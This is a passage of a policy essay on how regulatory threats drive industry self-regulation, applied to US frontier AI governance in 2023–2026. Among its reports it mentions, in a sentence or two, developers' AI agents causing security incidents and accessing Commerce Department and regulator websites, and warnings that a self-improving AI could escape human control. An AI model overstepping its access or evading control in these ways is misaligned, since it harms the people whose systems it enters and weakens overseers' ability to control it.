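Relatively modest steps made all three groups less likely to want the strict law. One such step was a promise of 40 miles per gallon. This added little, because existing rules already required cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 by 2020, although the promise would have applied to every car and not just to the average. The shift among activists is notable because they are the people most likely to start a campaign.

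The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part. This gives companies a political reason to recruit their competitors, as well as the economic one of preventing free riding. It also suggests that a programme like Responsible Care, which most chemical companies never joined, would be less useful for forestalling a law than its members might have hoped. The 1994 game ratings were better suited to that purpose because large retailers would not stock unrated games.

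These experiments probably overstate how easily companies can prevent a law by acting voluntarily. The survey asked people to take the voluntary step as given, without campaigners calling it a sham or a record of broken promises. People also saw the same question two or three times with one detail changed, which may have suggested that their answer should change, though the researchers included tests for this kind of reaction. Most of the laws were also outright bans. Someone who stopped supporting a ban on plastic containers might still have wanted a law on recycled content, but the survey would have recorded only their weaker support for the ban.

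Less support for a strict law does not always hurt the public. If labels on genetically modified food give people what they wanted, they no longer need a ban. In Egorov and Harstad's theoretical model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Malhotra and colleagues did not measure which of the voluntary steps would have been good substitutes for the law.

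### Threats, disasters and laws that never passed

None of these researchers could observe how likely a firm's managers thought a law was. Membership of conservation groups is only a rough guide, because a company in a state with few environmentalists may still fear action by Congress, and a company in California may have such good lobbyists that it isn't worried about new laws.

Industries threatened with regulation also differ from those that aren't. Legislators usually turn to an industry after an accident or a scandal, when its companies already face lawsuits, worried insurers and angry neighbours, so some improvement would follow even without the threat. King and Lenox found that companies with unusually high emissions in one year tended to improve faster the next, partly by chance, since an accidental release rarely happens twice in a row. They allowed for this in their comparison,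 but a researcher who only compared an industry before and after a threat would credit the threat with all of the improvement.

The hardest question is what would have happened without the voluntary rule. Most bills fail, so a bill that died after an industry regulated itself might have died anyway. Malhotra and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assigning the voluntary step themselves, but they measured opinions about a law, not whether a legislature would have passed one.

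Despite these gaps, the evidence that regulatory threats lead companies to adopt voluntary rules is fairly good. Case studies, the timing of industry codes and the pattern of toxic releases all support this, and Malhotra and colleagues showed that companies can gain from adopting such rules. The evidence that the rules then improve performance is much weaker. Toxic releases fell more where the apparent threat was greater, but joining the best-known voluntary programme did not make a chemical company clean up faster. None of these studies examined the employees who argued for caution.

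What companies do after adopting a self-regulation program may depend on whether someone outside the industry can still punish them for doing nothing. King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, judged it highly successful at reducing accident risk. It had advantages that the chemical industry lacked, including fewer companies and less competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice showed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

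## What makes a threat credible to a technology firm

When a senator or a minister demands better conduct, a firm has to guess whether anything will follow. Economists' models reduce this guess to p, the probability that a law will pass. In practice, a firm's lawyers and lobbyists check whether the official has the legal power to act, whether legislators have the votes or the executive has the will, whether the government knows enough to write and enforce a rule, how soon it would act, and how much the rule would cost. They also have to judge whether the government would leave the firm alone if it met the demand.

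### Legislators who mean it

In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck (2006) used game theory and ten case studies to work out when firms believe legislators' threats. In his theory, every threat contains a promise to drop the law if, and only if, the firm changes its conduct. Threats can be explicit or implicit, and firms sometimes act on threats they only anticipate.

Passing a law takes time and political favours, so a legislator whose threat has failed may prefer to let the matter go. A firm that expects this will refuse to comply. Halfteck considers three things that might change the firm's mind. The legislator may have made a commitment beforehand that would be embarrassing to abandon, may have a reputation for carrying out threats, or may be angry enough to pursue a law even when it isn't worth the trouble. Senator Kohl warned the video game makers at a public hearing, and a bill followed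 two months later. Álvarez Ugarte argues that formal steps like these show more commitment than words, and so probably affect firms more.

A firm can believe that a senator sincerely wants a law and still ignore the threat, because the senator may not have the votes. Halfteck therefore treats the chance of enactment separately from the legislator's sincerity. But firms may make some concessions even when a law is unlikely, so a legislator without a majority can sometimes win one that colleagues would never have voted for. The president cannot veto such a concession, and no court reviews it.

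For this reason Halfteck came to oppose legislative threats altogether, despite thinking that they often control conduct better than laws do. Halfteck would have legislators pass a law that takes effect after a delay and lapses under set conditions. The 1994 video game bill had some of these features. Under it, companies would have known when they had to produce ratings and that the federal commission would close as their reward.

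### States too weak to threaten

A government's threat to regulate has little force if the government cannot enforce its decisions, even when it has the legal power to act and sincerely intends to use it. In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) asked how much state private actors need in order to take on public tasks. The public most needs companies to regulate themselves where political institutions are too weak to impose rules, but companies there have little reason to fear that failing to do so will lead to a law.

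Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, describes two opposing incentives. As a government becomes more able to impose a rule, companies become more willing to cooperate, but the government becomes less willing because it can get what it wants without giving up any control. Voluntary arrangements therefore work best when the government's ability to impose a rule is moderate, which Börzel calls a "medium shadow of hierarchy". They are most likely to emerge in liberal democracies, where the public needs them least.

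Börzel divides a government's capacity into resources, the ability to coordinate its own agencies, and autonomy from groups that can block a decision. A government with plenty of money and staff may still be unable to threaten companies because too many people hold a veto. Unstable majorities and frequent changes of government also make companies doubt that a government will enforce an agreement. A weak government also has reason to avoid such agreements, because companies with more expertise may capture it.

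The United States is not a weak state in Börzel's sense, but its capacity varies by subject. The Commerce Department can stop a company from exporting a product without knowing much about how the product works. Writing a good safety test for an AI model takes specialists, most of whom work for the companies. President Trump admitted the difficulty in September 2026: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete. Duball reported both remarks in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

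The government has some technical expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from five large developers before release, but these agreements depend on the companies' consent. Börzel warns that a government that delegates a task because it cannot do the work itself cannot take the task back when private actors fail.

Companies sometimes act even without a capable government. Börzel describes multinational companies in South Africa that invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because the epidemic hurt their business and the state was not dealing with it. Börzel calls this the "shadow of anarchy". The companies limited prevention and treatment to employees and their families, and Börzel thought it might take pressure from society to extend the programmes to everyone else. An AI company might likewise tighten its security for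 fear of losing customers after an accident, but pay less attention to harms to strangers.

### Dates, costs and rewards

A firm can put off responding to a threat that has no date, and a distant date adds little pressure if the firm cares mostly about the next year. AI companies release new models every few months, so a rule that takes effect in two years will apply to products nobody has designed yet. The rule's supporters may also have lost office by then.

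The firm must also stand to lose much more from the threatened action than from restraint. Álvarez Ugarte considers internet platforms especially vulnerable because they make money under rules that spare them liability for what their users post. An official can pressure a platform just by proposing to remove that protection. AI developers have no equally settled protection for what their models write or do, so officials have less to take away. But developers can lose a great deal from a delayed release, especially if a competitor releases a model in the meantime.

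Finally, a firm that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. A government that can punish at will can easily make threats, but it struggles to convince firms that complying will spare them. It needs a record of restraint towards firms that did what it asked. Legislators also struggle to give this assurance, because they cannot bind the next legislature to a promise.

### Federal signals on AI from 2023 to June 2026

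In May 2023 the White House summoned the chief executives of four leading AI companies. Vice President Kamala Harris said afterwards that the administration was prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation. That July, seven companies made voluntary commitments on safety. But the prospect of a law was only partly a threat to them. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company that asks for licensing may be sincere, may expect licences to burden smaller competitors more, or both.

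President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. This gave the administration a real legal power without new legislation from Congress. The power was narrow, since developers had to file reports but did not need permission to release a model. It also depended on the president's continued support, and Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

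For more than a year, the federal government aimed its threats mostly at the states. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, a July 2025 action plan proposed limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state laws (federal preemption). AI companies had little reason in this period to expect strict federal rules, although states such as California were passing their own.

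In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in June made participation voluntary. It gave the government access to participating companies' models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

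Even this short-lived prospect of mandatory review may have influenced Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which agreed around the same time to federal testing before release. But Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, and the other three may simply have wanted to match them.

The government acted much more forcefully on June 12. CSIS describes an export control directive that blocked people who were not U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, its most advanced, presumably because it could not sort its customers by citizenship, and restored them nearly three weeks later, on July 1. The directive took effect at once, and the Commerce Department could issue it without a new law or the ability to judge Anthropic's safety work.

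The directive was a much less clear signal about good conduct. Anthropic had been cautious with Mythos two months earlier, yet its models were the ones the government blocked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also unpopular with Trump's supporters. Competitors could conclude that they should test dangerous models more carefully or that they should stay on good terms with the White House. Both conclusions fit the facts, but only the one about testing would help a safety team.

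### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By September, developers' own AI agents had caused a series of security incidents, and several company leaders were calling for slower development. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

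The document describes four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats.
- It will "empower an internal team" to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
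- It will have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- An independent committee of its board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that safety advocates did not consider a moral obligation enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers with false promises, but Duball pointed out that Trump left the commission off a list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

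Signatories presented the agreement as a first step. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing we will ever do", and Amodei also called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considered the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions open.

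This view has some merit. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had no outside checks in its first decade, whereas this agreement promises independent auditors and a board committee. An employee who objects to a release could take the objection to people outside the chain of command. Draft state and federal laws would require similar controls and audits, so companies that build these systems now could comply with a later law more cheaply and might oppose it less. The agreement also mentions future "laws or regulations", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read as leaving open the possibility of a tougher federal system.

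Critics saw the agreement as a substitute for law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had made a similar case against relying on companies' own rules in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which the Brookings Institution published shortly before the signing. He was concerned with how to make AI companies decide in the public interest. Two weeks after the signing, KQED reported in *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) that investors and company founders were delighted with the White House. KQED judged the country further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

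Statements from the government supported the critics. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Trump still opposed legislation, which made the government's vague mention of future laws a weak threat. In Halfteck's theory, a firm complies because the legislator will drop the law only if the firm does. Trump opposed a law whether or not the companies kept their word, so they had little to gain from keeping it.

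The companies may have signed for other reasons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned", a motive closer to Börzel's shadow of anarchy than to fear of Congress. The companies may also have wanted to please the president or reassure voters before the midterm elections five weeks later. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that a modest promise by a whole industry can reduce support for a strict law. If the companies wanted that effect, the agreement still did not stop members of Congress from proposing strict laws within ten weeks.

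### The midterms and the December bills

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A veto would be the main obstacle, because overriding it takes two thirds of each house.

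Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's approval. The law firm WilmerHale predicted both in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A committee that obtains a company's internal messages can embarrass its executives within weeks, even if no bill passes.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major AI proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

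| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

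The power to block a model would worry any developer, because having a model blocked would be costly. The SAFE AI Act also addresses the government's lack of technical knowledge, since evaluators who work inside a company can see things that it might not report. The bill's timetable makes it less threatening. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it expires and its sponsors have to start again. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the new Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, when Trump's appointees would still be running the Commerce Department.

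### Existing powers and pending bills

The June directive probably frightened AI companies more than any federal bill had, because it showed that the government could remove a product from the market overnight. But Anthropic withdrew its two models under orders, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how firms respond to threats. Better evidence comes from OpenAI, which Lawfare reports initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Lawfare also says that voluntary access and export controls together amount to a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaimed one.

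OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, because it was concerned about the model or wanted good relations with the government. The industry has paid for campaigns against bills, so companies clearly fear those too. A bill is a less immediate danger than an export directive, but it could create permanent duties for every developer, while a new president could drop a directive as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

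The two kinds of threat also affect different decisions. Export controls govern who may use a model and when a company can release it. They are poorly suited to making a company hire auditors, publish test results or listen to its safety staff, which a law could require directly. Their use also depends heavily on what officials want at the time. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. A safety researcher who wants another month of testing can remind managers of what happened to Anthropic in June, but has no published standard to show them that would protect their company from the same thing.

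## When a threat produces political resistance

When a firm expects a law, it can restrain itself early, campaign to stop the law, or try to change its requirements. Most of the economists' models leave out the last two options, although Glachant's includes lobbying by polluters. In practice, firms often choose those two, and some do all three at once.

### Complying, fighting or shaping the rule

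Whether a firm fights or complies depends partly on cost. The firm in the earlier example has a 30 percent chance of facing a law that would cost it 100. Suppose early restraint that satisfied the law's supporters would cost it 25. If a lobbying campaign costing 8 could cut the chance of a law to 10 percent, the firm's expected total cost would be 18, and it would fight. If the campaign could only cut the chance to 20 percent, the total would be 28, and the firm would do better to comply.

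Now suppose the law is 90 percent likely. If the firm spends 8 on lowering that chance to 70 percent, its expected total cost is 78. If it instead spends the 8 on weakening the law so that obeying it costs only 36, the expected total is about 40. Firms therefore tend to fight a law when they can probably stop it, and otherwise try to shape it. A company may start asking for regulation because it now thinks a law is more likely, even if its opinion of regulation hasn't changed.

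A firm that is losing with one part of government can also appeal to another. It can ask Congress to override a strict state law, or go to the legislature about a hostile agency.

Firms can fight a proposed rule more cheaply when they are united, because they can share the expense. But free riding can weaken a joint campaign, and a firm that would gain from the rule may spend money supporting it.

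### The container standard that a threat undid

In 2003 the European Commission threatened to legislate if freight companies did not adopt a common container. Five years later Europe still had no common container, and its rules were looser than before. Meyer reconstructed the case from documents and 18 interviews.

In the 1990s, Europe had many incompatible containers. The standard international container wasted space when companies filled it with European pallets, the platforms factories stack goods on. Road hauliers wanted light containers, while canal and sea operators wanted containers they could stack. The companies that combined rail and road transport had the most to gain from a single design, and in the mid-1990s they began working on one in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had agreed on the basic dimensions. Their container would hold up to 33 pallets,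 compared with 25 in the equivalent international one.

The Commission wanted the whole industry to adopt this design. It proposed to recognise the design as a voluntary European standard and hinted that it would later pass laws to require or subsidise its use. It refused to explain further. Rumours spread of tax incentives and of a ban on other containers after a few years. Companies took the threat seriously, partly because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on them.

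Companies that had stayed away from the committee now had a reason to join. Road, canal and short-sea operators came to defend their own designs or to block the new one. The committee lost its majority, and CEN never called a vote.

Opponents who could not afford the committee's technical work could still lobby politicians. The European Barge Union argued that many barges would fit only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, losing a quarter of their capacity. A deep-sea shipping company pointed out that containers with thinner walls could hold pallets and still fit on container ships, which the committee had said was impossible.

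The Commission had used a procedure that required approval from the European Parliament and from the Council, which represents national governments, so opponents had two more places to stop the standard. The Council dropped the proposal after one round of discussions. Parliament supported it, but narrowed the container to suit ships, so that it could no longer carry pallets. The Commission restored the width, but after a reshuffle the standard's opponents also became dominant in its transport department. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008. The department also reinterpreted the limits on vehicle size to permit 45-foot containers, which had been slightly too long, and the proposed container could not compete with them.

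Meyer (2013) explained the outcome as a shift in "policy image" and "venue", meaning how people see an issue and where they decide it. The committee had treated the container as a technical problem with a solution that would benefit everyone. In the political debate, it became a question of who would lose money. The Commission had wanted to move freight off the roads by combining several means of transport. Its opponents also offered a rival principle, which was to make each means of transport as efficient as possible and let the market choose between them. This gave governments little to do.

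The threat failed partly because these firms did not all want to avoid legislation. The companies that wrote the standard might have welcomed a law that imposed their own design on competitors. Meyer also argues that firms with different needs can agree on rules only in small, exclusive groups, and that a threat breaks up such groups by giving everyone else a reason to take part.

This case is a better warning about compatibility standards than about safety rules. A common container has to have one width, so some companies must lose, whereas two AI companies can test their models in different ways and both be safer. The standard might also have failed without the threat, because the rest of the industry had not adopted the committee's design in the six years before the threat was made. Some of the opponents' objections were good, and the committee had been able to ignore them.

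### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the AI safety bill SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The Hill reported that the bill would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose models caused severe harm.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, although Congress was not close to passing any. Several California Democrats in Congress also asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

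The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also warned against holding back innovation. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

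Once the legislature had passed SB 1047, the companies needed to persuade only Governor Newsom, which made the bill easier to fight. He may have had doubts about it regardless of their lobbying. A year after his veto, he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to test models before release. The resistance to SB 1047 therefore probably delayed and weakened regulation in California but did not prevent it.

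### The drive to override state laws

Opponents of state AI laws then turned to the federal government. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision. An attempt to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill also failed, and President Trump then issued the December executive order against state laws.

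A single national law has advantages, since a small company may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. But a national law that overrides state laws and puts little in their place mainly removes duties. Federal preemption also threatened the powers of governors and state legislators, many of them Republicans. They had no reason to take sides over AI safety until then, but like the freight operators, they got involved once the dispute affected them.

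The drive continued in 2026, when the White House recommended a light national law. In the House, a Republican and a Democrat sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which also contained preemption language, but by December the revised version left stronger state laws in place.

### Leading the Future

The industry also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman were also among the largest donors.

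Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto companies built a large fund and used it to attack candidates who favoured strict rules and help friendly ones in both parties. Such a fund can influence even legislators it spends nothing on, if they fear becoming the next target. The AI industry's advertisements need not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

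Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

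The industry's super PACs then mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and linked this to public anger about data centres and jobs. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

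These losses are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Democrats won almost everywhere and most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost. The effect on Congress may matter more. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected members to fear the industry's super PACs less.

### Companies that asked for rules

By September 2026, several leading companies were asking for regulation. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were raising alarms as researchers warned that a self-improving AI system could escape human control. That month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The companies had recent reasons for concern. Later in the month, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce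 Department and the financial regulator (Görgen, 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*).

The companies did not want the same rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five companies, including Microsoft's from 2023.

| Company | Government control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, with random assignment to companies |
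| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits under every state law |
| Google | Companies certify their own models to a body that the industry funds and the government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing |
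| Meta | No review before release, but government access to partly trained models | None mentioned |

OpenAI had changed its position on state laws since 2024 and now described them as a bridge to a national standard. Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thought the largest companies wanted to write the rules for everyone else. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but called the companies "a cartel by any other name", because they were also asking for exceptions to competition law. Gomez compared them to American credit rating agencies. In 1975 the financial regulator approved three agencies and never published criteria for approving others. There were still only three 25 years later, and the companies whose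 debt they rated paid them. The agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

Others made similar objections. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, stated that the American airline regulator had not approved a new major carrier in 40 years. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) noted that the American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial lead.

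Cohere has commercial interests of its own. In July it had signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Anthropic did not sign the letter. Approval before release could be especially burdensome for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them afterwards.

A company can gain from a rule that is also good for the public, so the details of each proposal matter more than the motive behind it. Google's proposal comes closest to what Gomez warned about, since the industry would pay for the body that oversees it. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would stop a company from choosing a lenient one, and an agency that could block dangerous models could also block Anthropic's. Rules that apply only to the largest models, as SB 1047's would have, put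 most of the cost on established companies.

The objection about competition law is harder to answer. Maxwell and colleagues favoured leaving companies free to agree on joint restraint, but that freedom could also let the largest AI companies set standards that smaller ones cannot afford to meet. Public standards that any company can qualify under would reduce this risk.

### Lobbying and complying at once

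Resistance to AI laws does not seem to have made companies abandon their safety work. Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks by the time of the SB 1047 veto, and both updated them in 2025. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, yet the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and asked for independent audits. Mark Zuckerberg rejected review before release but signed the Joint Commitment, which promises outside auditors.

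Companies can adopt voluntary measures and lobby against regulation at the same time, because lobbying costs them little compared with developing models and different departments do the work. Surveys by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voluntary measures can even help a campaign against a law. A published framework is therefore poor evidence that a company has stopped resisting.

Successful lobbying could reduce safety effort in ways that outsiders would not notice. In the basic bargaining model, a campaign that cuts the chance of a law from 30 to 10 percent lowers the maximum restraint a firm will accept from 5.5 to 3.2. Inside a company, a safety researcher would find it harder to argue convincingly that a test would soon be compulsory.

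Hashim expected companies to soften their opposition after the midterms, to avoid upsetting Congress and to prepare for a possible Democratic president in 2028. The softening began before the election. It may reflect growing concern about AI as well as a lower chance of stopping a law, and a company's public statements would look much the same whichever reason was behind them.

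## How unclear law gave equal-opportunity officers power inside firms

The best evidence on whether legal pressure strengthens internal advocates comes from American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination at work but did not specify how employers should prevent it. By 1985 many employers had an equal-opportunity officer, although no law required most of them to appoint one.

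### From an outside threat to a change in conduct

The claim that outside threats empower internal advocates combines five premises. Executives fear a sanction, and they don't know how to avoid it. Specialists inside the firm claim to know how. Executives therefore give the specialists a budget, access to senior managers and a say in decisions, and the firm's conduct changes as a result.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would break it |
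|---|---|---|
| Executives fear a sanction | Firms act when lawsuits and inspections increase | Firms act just as much when nobody enforces the law |
| They do not know what will avert it | Firms try many different measures | Firms follow an official checklist without expert help |
| Specialists persuade them that they know | Firms with ties to the specialists' professions create offices sooner | Executives design the response themselves |
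| Executives give specialists money, access and a say | Specialists can change or delay a decision | Specialists write reports that managers ignore |
| Conduct changes | Different people get jobs and promotions after the specialists arrive | Offices spread, but the same kinds of people get the jobs |

The argument depends on regulatory ambiguity, in which a legal duty is unclear and firms must work out what will satisfy regulators. An ordinary manager can follow a precise rule, so an expert in interpreting it has less to offer.

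### A vague law without and with penalties

In 1960, employers in most of the United States could legally refuse to hire Black people and could fire women for marrying (Dobbin and Kalev, 2021). In 1961 President Kennedy ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" against discrimination, but did not define the term. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not define discrimination either.

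Employers did little at first. In *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), Dobbin and Sutton surveyed 279 employers and found that none had an equal-opportunity office or officer before 1968. The law was already vague, but the government rarely punished anyone under it.

The risk grew in the early 1970s. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that a job test could be illegal if it put one group at a disadvantage, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. In 1972 Congress gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces the act, the power to sue. Discrimination suits rose from several hundred a year to more than 5,000 by the late 1970s. Unclear law alone had not worried employers much, which supports the premise about fear.

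Employers also had good reason to be unsure what would protect them, because courts repeatedly changed their rulings on hiring quotas and job tests. By the end of the 1970s Kenneth Marino, a management researcher, counted 33 new antidiscrimination practices in wide use. Marino advised executives to set up a special office, mainly to show a good-faith effort.

Dobbin and Sutton contrast this with France, which told employers to reserve 3 percent of jobs for disabled people. French firms did not develop the elaborate internal employment rules that American firms did. The comparison fits the argument about ambiguity, but France's more centralised government and different tradition of state control over business could also explain the difference.

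### The spread of specialist offices

In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), the sociologist Lauren Edelman examined personnel practices in 52 organisations and concluded that the civil rights laws had made arbitrary treatment of employees seem illegitimate. Employers responded by adopting formal procedures to protect employees.

Edelman's 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* explained why employers had so much freedom in how they responded to equal-opportunity laws. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), Edelman identified three features of these laws: unclear terms, rules about employers' procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. If one employer's new office or procedure survived a legal challenge, others were likely to copy it.

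An employer complies symbolically when it sets up offices, policies and procedures that signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct the law targets. A new office doesn't prove that compliance is only symbolic, because its staff may go on to change how the firm hires. But company offices had few resources. Edelman found that the average affirmative action office in a company had fewer than two employees, compared with more than seven in a public agency.

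Dobbin and Sutton measured how fast such offices spread. The 279 employers in their sample, from 13 sectors in California, New Jersey and Virginia, reported when they had created each kind of office between 1955 and 1985. They studied the civil rights laws, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and a 1974 law on pensions and other benefits. They estimated how likely an employer without an office was to create one in a given year. The table shows their estimates converted into multiples of the rate before each law.

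| Type of office | Start of the new legal period | Rate from then until 1980 | Rate in 1981–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 1970 | 8.1 times | 7.8 times |
| Equal opportunity | 1972 | 6.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Benefits | 1974 | 3.9 times | 3.9 times |
| Health and safety | 1970 | 1.7 times (not significant) | 5.3 times |
| Labour relations | No major new law (1970 used for comparison) | 0.7 times (not significant) | 1.2 times (not significant) |

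These multiples apply to employers in ordinary sectors such as banking and retail that had no legal office and no employment lawyer on retainer. They are also imprecise, and the estimate of 6.8 for equal opportunity could be anything from about 2 to 21. Still, employers did not create labour relations offices at a higher rate, so the growth in the other types of office was probably not just a general increase in bureaucracy. By 1985, 40 percent of the employers had an equal-opportunity office or officer.

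Safety offices are an exception, since employers did not clearly create more of them until after 1980. The survey may have missed earlier growth in existing offices because it counted only new ones. A 1978 study of chemical and aerospace companies, which Dobbin and Sutton cite, found that the typical firm had either created a safety department or enlarged the one it had.

### How much power the specialists gained

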